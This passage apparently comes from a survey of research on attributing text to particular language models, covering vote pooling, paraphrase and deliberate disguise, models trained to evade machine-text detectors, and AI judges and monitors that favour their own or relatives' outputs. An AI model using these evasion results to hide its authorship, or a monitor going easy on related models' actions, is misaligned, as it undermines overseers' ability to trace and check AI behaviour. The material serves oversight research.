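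The method was much less reliable with configurations it had not seen. When these made up 10% of the total, it correctly labelled 41% of them as unseen, and only 23% of its "unseen" labels were correct. A regulator could therefore check a service against a list of approved configurations more easily than recognise a new configuration.

For a monitor, this means a change in an AI system's writing is not by itself evidence of a different model. Two instances of the same model may write differently if they have different roles in a team, and one instance may write differently after its operator edits its instructions.

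### Pooling many texts

An investigator can calculate how many texts a majority vote needs. Suppose a classifier chooses between two models and is right with probability *p* on each text. If the errors are independent and all *n* texts come from one source, the probability that a majority of the classifier's answers are correct is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

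where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* texts out of *n*, and *n* is odd so that there can be no tie. A simpler approximation gives the number of texts needed:

*n* ≈ *z*² *p*(1 − *p*) / (*p* − ½)²

Here *z* is 1.28 when the required reliability is 90% and 2.33 when it is 99%. The table applies this to three accuracies that Modarres and colleagues measured, but uses the exact formula for the smallest numbers.

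| Pair | Accuracy on one text | Texts for 90% reliability | Texts for 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.9% | 3 | About 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 62.1% | About 27 | About 90 |
| The same Llama pair, paraphrased and normalised | 54.7% | About 185 | About 600 |

The number of texts needed for attribution depends mainly on the square of the margin over chance. Paraphrase and normalisation cut the margin for the Llama pair from 12.1 points to 4.7, so attribution is still possible but needs about seven times as many texts. For two identical instances with the same input, *p* is exactly one half, so the margin is zero and no number of texts is enough.

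The same reasoning applies to more than two candidates, using the most frequent answer instead of the majority. For the three seeds that Suzuki and colleagues compared, about 125 texts would give 99% reliability if DeBERTa's errors were split evenly between the two wrong models. For models that differed only in their starting weights, it would take about 470.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin asked six sizes of Qwen3 for short random numbers or strings. Accuracy at identifying which size had written the answers rose from 62% with one answer to 95% with 48. Their analysis also shows that evidence accumulates over separate requests, not in proportion to the length of an answer, so cutting one long text into ten pieces doesn't produce ten independent texts.

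Independence is often a poor assumption even for separate texts. Several messages may concern the same subject, belong to one conversation or follow the same system prompt, so that whatever misleads the classifier once will mislead it again. If every pair of errors has a correlation *ρ*, then *n* texts are worth only about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 600 texts are worth about 19, and no collection, however large, is worth more than 20. A majority vote on the paraphrased Llama texts would then be right only about two times in three, instead of 99% of the time.

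An average accuracy can also hide a bias towards one model. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of model A's texts but only 40% of model B's. Its average accuracy is 60%, yet it attributes most of B's texts to A. An investigator who knows both rates can correct for this when judging which model wrote a set of texts. The classifier should attribute about 80% of the texts to A if A wrote them and about 60% if B did, so the threshold for naming A should be near 70% rather than 50%.

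The calculation also fails if the texts come from more than one source. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a provider that sends some requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper model. A majority vote would still pick the advertised model, which wrote most of the texts, and would miss the substitution. The auditor has to look for a small drop in that model's share of the votes. With a classifier that is 62.1% accurate on both models, replacing 10% of the answers lowers the share from 62.1% to 59.7%. Detecting this drop with a 5% false alarm rate and a 5% miss rate would take about 4,400 texts, and four times as many if the provider replaced only 5% of the answers.

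Substitution by a less similar model is much easier to detect. Using random numbers and strings from 17 commercial and open models, Zhang, Zhang and Qin typically needed about 32 requests when 10% of the answers came from another model, and about 64 when 5% did. Mei and colleagues detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests to real services. Detection takes fewer requests because an unrelated model sometimes gives an answer that the advertised model would almost never give, so the auditor needs only enough requests to see a few of these. Close relatives seldom give such answers, so the auditor has to add up small differences over many requests.

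## Rewriting and deliberate disguise

In the experiments so far, a text went through at most one paraphrase, and nobody rewrote it to hide its author. Someone who wants to hide the author can paraphrase a text several times, ask a model to write it in another person's style, or train a model to write in a way that detectors miss.

How well a disguise works depends heavily on the classifier's training. A naive classifier has trained only on unaltered text, while a retrained classifier has also trained on text rewritten the same way and labeled with its original author. Suppose model A often writes "certainly" where model B writes "of course", and a paraphraser usually turns these into "definitely" and "naturally". The naive classifier loses its clue, but a retrained one can learn the new words and do as well as before.

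No classifier can exceed the ceiling set by D, the distance between the two models' output probabilities. If a rewriter sees only the text, and so treats it the same way whoever wrote it, then

D(after rewriting) ≤ D(before rewriting)

Rewriting can destroy evidence about a text's source but cannot add any. The accuracy of a classifier retrained on rewritten text gives a lower limit on how much evidence is left. A naive classifier, trained only on the original text, can score far below that limit because its accuracy also falls when rewriting changes the form of the evidence without destroying it.

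### Up to seven rounds of paraphrase

In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) measured how repeated paraphrasing affects naive classifiers. Their texts came from people and from six language models, including ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5), Google's PaLM 2 and the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models. The texts covered seven kinds of writing, including news articles, scientific abstracts, Reddit posts and Yelp reviews. Each model continued the first 30 words of human texts, so all seven sources wrote about the same subjects.

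The researchers trained the classifiers on half the texts. They paraphrased the other half three times, each time rewriting the previous version. They did this separately with ChatGPT, PaLM 2 and two specialised paraphrasing programs: Pegasus, which rewrites one sentence at a time, and Dipper, which rewrites whole passages. The table gives the average F1 score of their best classifier, a fine-tuned BERT. Guessing would score about 0.14.

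| Paraphraser | Original text | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Dipper | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Pegasus | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The first round of paraphrasing caused most of the drop in score. For three kinds of text, the researchers continued to seven rounds with ChatGPT and Dipper. For scientific abstracts, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.39 after one paraphrase by ChatGPT, then stayed between 0.29 and 0.33 from the second round to the seventh. Dipper lowered it to 0.16 by the third round, about what guessing would give. The two tools probably differ because ChatGPT has little left to change in text already in its own style, while Dipper's settings specify the same degree of change every time.

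BERT had the highest score on the original texts but lost the most when they were paraphrased. A much simpler classifier, which counted strings of two to five characters, scored 0.61 on the originals and 0.35 after ChatGPT had paraphrased them once, slightly better than BERT on the same paraphrases. Accuracy on unaltered text is therefore a poor guide to which classifier will do best on paraphrased text.

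To explain the losses, Tripto and colleagues measured how much each version differed from the original. They represented style by 623 features, such as punctuation and function words, and content by an embedding. Scores fell more where the style had changed more, a statistically significant correlation. This fits the idea that paraphrase misleads a classifier by changing the style, although the researchers never varied style on its own. They also report that style changed more than content, but this is weaker evidence because the two were measured on different scales.

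The researchers didn't retrain any classifier on the paraphrases, so the experiment can't show how much evidence about the author remained in them. Training on paraphrases made a large difference in Armstrong's study of financial texts, and the scores of the retrained classifiers in the two large attribution studies fell far less than BERT's did here. Much of BERT's fall from 0.77 to 0.33 may therefore have happened because it hadn't been trained to use the evidence that remained.

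Even light rewriting makes a retrained classifier less accurate. When Modarres and colleagues paraphrased about a third of the sentences in answers without formatting or punctuation, accuracy fell by 5.6 points, half as much as when they paraphrased the whole text.

### Who wrote a rewritten text?

In all these scores, a classifier counts as wrong unless it names the original author. Tripto and colleagues question that assumption with the puzzle of the ship of Theseus. Its owners replace its planks one by one until none of the original wood remains, and philosophers disagree about whether it is still the same ship.

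Researchers on machine-written text have made conflicting assumptions about who the author of a paraphrased text is. Some test detectors on paraphrased machine text and count each miss as the detector's error, which assumes that the original author is still the author. Others have a language model paraphrase human writing and label the result as machine-written, which treats the paraphraser as the new author.

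The choice changes the results dramatically. These are BERT's F1 scores before and after one paraphrase by ChatGPT:

| Kind of text | Original text | Paraphrased, original author correct | Paraphrased, ChatGPT correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Reddit opinion posts | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

The last column probably makes the classifier look somewhat better than it is. If ChatGPT counts as the author of everything it rewrote, a test with seven authors must also include unaltered texts by the other six, and a naive classifier identifies the authors of those well.

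The better assumption depends on the kind of writing. Tripto and colleagues also trained BERT to tell human text from ChatGPT's, then tested it on text that ChatGPT had paraphrased. It often still classified paraphrased news articles by journalists as human, but usually classified Reddit users' paraphrased answers as ChatGPT's. For news, its F1 score was 0.83 if paraphrased human articles counted as human and 0.60 if they counted as ChatGPT's. For answers to questions on Reddit, the scores were 0.51 and 0.88.

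Tripto and colleagues conclude that who counts as the author of a paraphrased text depends on the purpose. In a plagiarism case the ideas matter, so the original author should keep the credit. Detecting machine text depends on wording, so a heavily paraphrased text should count as the paraphraser's. Similarly, an investigator monitoring AI systems needs to identify the original author to find out which model came up with a false claim, but the rewriter to check which model sent the final message, and a classifier that gives only one name can't do both.

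### The rewriter's fingerprint

When BERT misidentified the source of a text paraphrased by ChatGPT or PaLM 2, its answer was usually the paraphrasing model. A chat model therefore replaces the original fingerprint with its own. In one example, ChatGPT paraphrased an abstract by the Chinese model GLM-130B. On a scale where 1 means identical, the paraphrase's style had a similarity of 0.898 to the original and 0.976 to an abstract ChatGPT had written itself on the same subject. The content was still closer to the original, at 0.952 against 0.891.

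With Dipper and Pegasus, the wrong answers were spread more evenly over the candidates. This could have happened only because neither program was on the candidate list. To check, the researchers took ChatGPT or PaLM 2 off the list and trained BERT again. Most of the wrong answers then went to one of the remaining language models, so the uneven pattern doesn't depend on the rewriting model being on the list. A naive classifier can therefore confidently name a model that neither wrote nor rewrote the text.

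Some of what a rewriter adds is common to many assistants. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style. All three models moved every feature in the same direction. They used fewer function words, contractions and first-person pronouns, and their words were longer and more varied. Using style alone, van Nuenen could match only 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites to their original stories, and did barely better than chance with Claude's and Gemini's.

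The models differed in how far they moved these features, with the average change ranging from 0.60 standard deviations for one model to 1.45 for another. A classifier might therefore still tell which model had rewritten a story, but van Nuenen didn't test this. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but didn't reverse them. It mostly stopped the models from adding literary flourishes, and did less to keep the contractions and pronouns they tend to remove.

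A paraphraser from the same family as the original author might preserve more of the fingerprint than one from another family. None of these studies tests this directly. Tripto and colleagues found that ChatGPT's texts kept their style when ChatGPT paraphrased them, but that result is ambiguous because the paraphrases would look like ChatGPT's writing whether ChatGPT had kept the original wording or replaced all of it.

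A better test would take texts from two closely related models, such as two sizes of Llama, and have a Llama model and a GPT model each paraphrase them. It would then compare how well a classifier can tell the two sources apart in each set of paraphrases. Existing attribution studies leave the question open. Modarres and colleagues used a single paraphraser. Sun and colleagues compared two and found similar results, but reported only an average over five assistants. That average could hide a larger effect on the assistant from the same family as GPT-4o mini, one of the paraphrasers.

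### Synonyms and translation

Simpler rewriting tools also reduce a naive classifier's accuracy. In *Two Birds with One Stone*, Rao, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish human news articles from machine-written ones and to identify which of eight models wrote the latter. They then altered 500 English texts in two ways. Mutant-X replaced words with synonyms and rearranged phrases, and a translation program translated the texts into French and back.

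Averaged over the eight models, accuracy on the original texts was 74.7%. It fell by 3.8 points after synonym replacement and by 11.5 after translation. Synonym replacement had the largest effect on GPT-4's texts, where accuracy fell by 9.0 points, and almost none on those of Meta's OPT-66B, where it fell by 0.6. Rao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's vocabulary is more distinctive, so replacing words with synonyms removes more of what identifies it. With only 500 texts divided among so many authors, some of these differences may be due to chance.

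Translation reduced accuracy most for the models that were already hard to identify. The four models with original accuracies below 70% lost 14.2 points on average, while the other four, all above 85%, lost 8.9 points. One of the hard models was Alpaca, which its developers had trained on the outputs of another candidate, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The classifier often confused the two even in the original texts. Closely related models differ only in small details of wording, which translation can easily remove.

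### Training a model to escape detection

Deliberate disguise usually has a specific aim, such as fooling a detector or writing like a particular person. Most experiments measure whether the result passes as human, which is easier to determine than which model wrote it.

Many detectors are easy to fool. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports tests of detectors on text from versions of Llama and Gemma that researchers had trained to change their writing style. The detectors lost between 5 and 35 points on average, depending on the model and the kind of text. One detector, Mage, had caught 99% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 5% of human ones. At the same false alarm rate, it caught less than 20% of texts by the retrained models.

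StyleDetect, a detector based on a broader measure of style, did much better. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) tested several disguises on Reddit comments. Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used detector, uses the probability that a language model assigns to each word. StyleDetect compares a text with 100 known machine texts, using a style embedding trained to distinguish human authors from each other. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so guessing gives 50%.

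| Disguise | Fast-DetectGPT | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|
| *Three open models* | | |
| None | 65% | 97% |
| Training against Fast-DetectGPT | 35% | 96% |
| Training against StyleDetect | 65% | 96% |
| *Texts rewritten afterwards* | | |
| None | 71% | 98% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o mini | 59% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini told to copy a person's style | 69% | 98% |
| Paraphrase by Dipper | 81% | 89% |
| TinyStyler, a style-transfer program | 89% | 87% |

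After a model was trained against Fast-DetectGPT, the detector rated its comments as more human than comments written by people. Training hardly affected StyleDetect, even when it targeted StyleDetect. TinyStyler lowered StyleDetect's score the most, but Fast-DetectGPT caught its output much more easily than it caught the original comments.

StyleDetect is naive in the sense used here, because its 100 examples came from the models before any disguise. Those examples alone don't explain its success, since a detector that used them with an embedding of meaning scored only 64% to 67% on the open models. So a naive detector can be robust if it relies on features that the disguise doesn't change.

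Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that "more human" is too vague a target because there is no single human style. To test this, they trained a rewriter to imitate particular people. On single disguised texts, every detector they tried performed close to guessing. The disguise weakened when detectors averaged scores over several texts from the same source. The study measured this with a stricter version of the same measure, which allows at most 1% false alarms and gives about 0.5 for guessing. For blog posts by newer models, the best detector scored 0.59 on one disguised text, 0.87 on five, 0.98 on ten and 1.00 on 25. Reddit comments and Amazon reviews were harder to detect, with scores of 0.68 and 0.62 on ten texts.

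None of these detectors had examples of the rewriter's output. A retrained detector might need fewer texts, but the researchers report no such test.

The style that survives a disguise may be little help in identifying which model wrote the text. Rivera Soto and colleagues gave StyleDetect examples from one model and tested it on text by another. On text by the 14-billion-weight Qwen3, it scored 0.92 with examples from that model, 0.91 with examples from the 8-billion version and 0.88 with examples from Mistral NeMo. StyleDetect therefore mostly measures a style that all these models share. Its high scores show that the disguised text still looked machine-written, but not that anyone could have traced it to one model, let alone told the two sizes of Qwen3 apart.

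### Prompts to write like someone else

A model can take on some of a person's habits and still be recognisable as a machine. When GPT-4o mini was given examples of a person's writing and told to copy the style, StyleDetect's score did not change. Desai and colleagues studied whether an imitation resembles its target. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write two Reddit comments in the style of each of 565 users, giving it only the username and the forum. Then they showed each comment to Opus 5.5 separately and asked who had written it.

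The result depended on what Opus 5.5 had learned about the user. It named the target from at least one imitation for 45% of the 166 users whom it rated as familiar and had identified from their real comments. It did so for 4% of the 219 users whom it rated as familiar but had not identified, and for none of the 149 users who were neither familiar nor identified.

Since the same model wrote and judged the imitations, a comment could succeed by matching Opus 5.5's own idea of a user, including the subjects that user tends to discuss. Desai and colleagues point out that the test doesn't measure whether a human reader would be convinced. It does show that a writer can use a disguise to cause a wrong attribution, so an investigator can't treat a confident match as proof of authorship.

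### What rewriting leaves of a human author

Desai and colleagues also tested rewriting as a way for people to stay anonymous. Gemini 4 Argon rewrote each text twice, with instructions to make the author's style harder to identify while keeping the content. Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the author without a list of candidates. The private reviews in the table are peer reviews of computer science papers, written by six people who were never publicly named as reviewers. The figures after rewriting are averages over the two versions.

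| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 40.7% | 14.9% |
| Public peer reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 20.1% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 31.7% | 25.0% |

Rewriting removed more than half of the correct answers for private reviews but only about a tenth of Opus 5.5's for research papers, probably because a paper's subject reveals more about who wrote it than about who reviewed it. In a separate test on 34 recent papers, Opus 5.5 named one of the authors for 76% of the papers from the full text, and for 53% when given only the title and abstract and asked who works on the problem. Given only the title and abstract of the paper under review, it named the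 reviewer 2.0% of the time, compared with 28.4% from the review itself.

A review can still contain clues that a rewriter would keep as part of the content. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 80% of the unaltered public reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, but for only 17% of the others. Well-known writers are also hard to disguise. Opus 5.5 named the writer for 32 out of 34 stories by people it rated as very familiar, and still did so for an average of 27.5 after rewriting.

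Subject matter is usually less useful for identifying a language model than for identifying a researcher, because a model has no research field or list of publications. The small losses for research papers are therefore a poor guide to how identifiable a model's writing would be after the same treatment.

Some of the losses in the table may also come from the way Desai and colleagues prompted the detectors. Their prompt requires the name of a human author, and detectors do badly with it when a text looks machine-written. The detectors named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of the public reviews that Pangram, a commercial detector, had labelled as AI-generated. A rewritten text could have misled them in the same way even if it still contained useful evidence. They also had no examples of rewritten text by known authors. An investigator with a suspect could run that person's published work through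 the same rewriter and compare the results, which would be closer to using a retrained classifier.

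## Models judging their own and their relatives' writing

Developers use language models to grade other models' answers, choose training examples and look for harmful behaviour. The judge is often the model that wrote the text, or a close relative of it, and might be too lenient if it recognised the style. A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own texts higher than they deserve, and family preference when it does the same for texts by other models in its family. Both can occur without recognition, because the judge may have the same preferences as the model that wrote the text or make the same mistakes.

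### The first self-recognition experiments

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. They then showed each model two summaries of the same article, its own and one by another model or a person, and asked which it had written. They asked twice, with the order reversed, because models often favour a summary for its position. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could distinguish its own summaries only from those written by people. When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did much better than guessing. It rarely said it had written a summary, but it gave "yes" a higher probability when the summary was its own.

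All three models also tended to prefer their own summaries. To test whether recognition was the reason, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own work, which raised accuracy above 90%. The better a version recognised its summaries, the more it favoured them. Versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fitted the same trend. The researchers note that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

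Ackerman and a colleague later studied the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 in more detail in *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025). The model either saw two texts and picked its own, or saw one text and answered yes or no to whether it had written it. In interim results, the chat version distinguished its own texts from human ones 66% to 73% of the time in pairs. With single texts, it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human one 58% to 83% of the time. Chance was 50% for both.

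Much of Llama's apparent skill at telling its own texts from other models' came from differences in length, and most of it disappeared once the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also tell Llama's texts from human ones, so Llama may only need to know how people write to tell its own texts from theirs. However, the researchers found a direction in Llama's internal activations that they could adjust to make the model claim or deny having written a text.

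Another early study, *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found no consistent self-recognition in ten models. It had models write "security questions" and then pick out their own answer from several. They tended to choose the answer that seemed best, whichever model had written it. Tests that ask a model to pick its own text from a pair may also be measuring this preference.

### Recognising a style without knowing whose it is

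In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then judged whether it had written each text. Always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones.

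When the models chose the author from a list of all ten models, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though those models had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-5 once ruled out GPT-5 as the author on the grounds that it had not been released. A model that can detect differences in style can therefore still fail this test if it can't identify itself by name.

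These results no longer describe the best models. Desai and colleagues found that some of these models can often identify the source of a single text. But they do this for other labs' texts as well as for their own lab's, so they need only have learned how each lab's models write.

A model's higher accuracy on its own texts can also be misleading. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), a Claude model without special training identified 79.1% of its own political analyses, 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's. The researchers see this as evidence of self-recognition, but the model may again have answered "Claude" by default.

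A model can also react to its own writing without being asked about it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions, which is low when a model gives most of the probability to a few tokens. They had five chat models from different families read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had its lowest entropy when reading its own answers. The effect grew with model size and was almost absent in models with about 2 billion weights. A base model did not show it.

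Part of the explanation is that a model's own text contains few tokens to which it assigns low probability. The researchers found an internal measure of how improbable the tokens are and showed that changing it changes the entropy. This effect requires no concept of authorship. The models could also report when someone else had written the start of their reply, but they used a different internal mechanism for that. The experiment did not include text from closely related models, which might lower the entropy almost as much.

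Other research examines how a model tracks its own part in a conversation. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) examined 25 open models and found that 13 represent their own messages differently from everyone else's. Seven of those 13 could recognise their earlier messages, and none of the other models could. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model may compare the text with what it had been about to write. A monitor that receives a message in a new conversation has neither its own earlier turns nor a record of what it intended to write, so it would have to rely on the text.

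### How much self-preference is real?

A model judging answers may prefer its own because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with checkable answers and found that it was often true of strong models. The preference was harmful mostly on questions the judge had answered incorrectly.

These cases need a further control, because a judge that can't solve a problem may vote almost at random. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore measured

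Δ = *s*(the judge's own inferior answer) − *s*(another model's inferior answer)

where *s* is the probability that the judge votes for that answer over a better one. Both answers compete against the same better answer, so a judge that is merely confused should favour them equally. The researchers applied this to four earlier experiments, including that of Panickssery and colleagues. These are some of their results:

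| Judge | Task | Average *s* for its own inferior answers | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | Mathematics | 42.7% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the originally measured self-preference remained. GPT-4's preference for its own inferior summaries disappeared, though that result depends on GPT-5's ratings of which summaries were inferior. Some larger models still clearly preferred their own wrong answers.

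Newer judges still show some bias towards their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answers. Telling the judges who had written each answer made the bias slightly smaller. By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels stating the author shifted judges' verdicts on identical material.

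The effect of such labels also differs between models. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which Claude models rated transcripts that they were told Claude had written. Haiku 4.5 rated these transcripts measurably more favourably, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

A model can judge the same text differently depending on where it appears in a conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten frontier models as monitors of code and computer use. They often rated an action more favorably when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when it came from outside the conversation. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated, and weak or absent for actions by other models or people. A developer can avoid this bias by showing the monitor the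 action in a new conversation, but the text will still carry the stylistic fingerprint of the model that wrote it.

### Whether judges favour their relatives

If Qwen's answers are better, a Qwen judge will often choose them even if it doesn't favour its own family, and so will every other judge. To separate quality from favouritism, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared different judges on the same family's answers. They used models of two sizes from each of four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), and no judge scored its own text. The table shows how often each family's answers won, counting a tie as half a win.

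| Family that wrote the answer | With a judge from the same family | Average with the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every family did better with its own judge, by 6.7 points on average. The more obvious method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, would have shown a bias of 16 points for Qwen and almost none for Yi, mostly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's were the worst.

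Better quality is unlikely to explain the 6.7 points, because the preference remained when the researchers controlled for which answer two human raters had agreed was better. Much of the preference may come from familiarity. On average, a judge gave each token in a relative's answer a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families' answers. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. A relative's fingerprint could therefore influence a judge by making the text easier to predict, even if the judge doesn't identify the family. But this evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't change predictability while keeping everything else the same.

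Other studies differ on how common family preference is. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gemma and Llama judges favoured their smaller relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its smaller relatives. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five of six judges favoured their own answers, but two of the six were biased against their families. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were slightly less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own family.

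Roytburg and colleagues provide indirect evidence that judges favour their relatives' answers only weakly. Some of the inferior answers in their control group came from the judge's own family. If judges had strongly favoured those answers, removing them would have made self-preference look larger, but removing them hardly changed the results. Relatives' answers may have been too small a part of the control group for this to be a sensitive test.

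### Shared mistakes

A monitor can miss a relative's error because it would have made the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

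Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2.2 points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second, after allowing for the other characteristics the researchers measured. Accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so an unrelated monitor is less independent than it may seem.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of this similarity called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

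κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

The observed agreement, *c*_obs, is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement, *c*_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If every question has *m* options,

*c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*m* − 1)

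where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give the correct option. The measure is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree with certainty.

Suppose two models agree on 90% of four-option questions and always give their chosen answer a probability of 100%. If both are 90% accurate, they would agree 81% of the time by chance, and κ is 0.46. If both are 50% accurate, chance agreement is 33% and κ is 0.85. The same agreement is much stronger evidence of similarity in the less accurate pair, because most of it must come from making the same mistakes or answering the same half of the questions correctly.

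The researchers had nine models judge whether written answers by 39 models were right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of its 7-billion-parameter relative's answers correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though Llama scored 10 points higher than the relative on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

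Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. When they trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, the strong models improved more on tasks where the strong and weak models' errors differed more.

Shared mistakes may account for some results that look like self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judge models whether programs would pass particular tests, then compared the verdicts with the actual results. GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to pass its own failing code than failing code by unrelated models. It judged 97% of all cases correctly, so the ratio compares small error rates. GPT-5 could have recognised its own code, but it could also have misunderstood a problem the same way when writing the program and judging it. The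 effect was much weaker for simple instructions such as avoiding commas, where only two of twelve judges clearly favoured themselves.

For a monitor, the obvious remedy is a second opinion from a model from another family, and *Chain-of-Models* (2026) supports this. The study gave judges misleading cues, such as a user's stated preference, and had a second model check their verdicts. A Qwen model checking a Qwen judge corrected only a fraction of the errors. Which outside model worked best depended on the kind of cue. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

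### Does removing the fingerprint remove the favour?

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their choices. Each model then chose between its own answer and another model's, only one of which was correct. Models were more likely to prefer their own wrong answers when they recognised those answers as their own.

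The researchers then replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. All five judges tended to recognise their answers less often and to choose the correct one more often. Four additional judges showed the same changes:

| Judge | Chose the correct answer when its own was wrong, before | After | Recognised its own answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
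| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Human raters found no difference in quality between the original and altered answers. The change also affected judges' assessments of their own answers more than their assessments of other models' answers. Both results make it unlikely that the altered answers were simply worse. But the improvement wasn't closely related to recognition. Mistral Small improved the most, although it rarely recognised its original answers and its recognition fell by only about one point. The synonyms may also have made the text less predictable to the judge, which would fit the familiarity that Awuni and colleagues measured.

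A more thorough change had the opposite effect. When Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the competing answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style, recognition and harmful self-preference both rose. They suggest that when the answers don't differ in style, a judge picks the one it agrees with and identifies it as its own. Alternatively, the judges may have made the competing answers less convincing when they rewrote them.

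When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to three judges in this setting, only Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own wrong answers, by 6.5 points. The original experiment may therefore have had less true self-preference to remove than it seemed.

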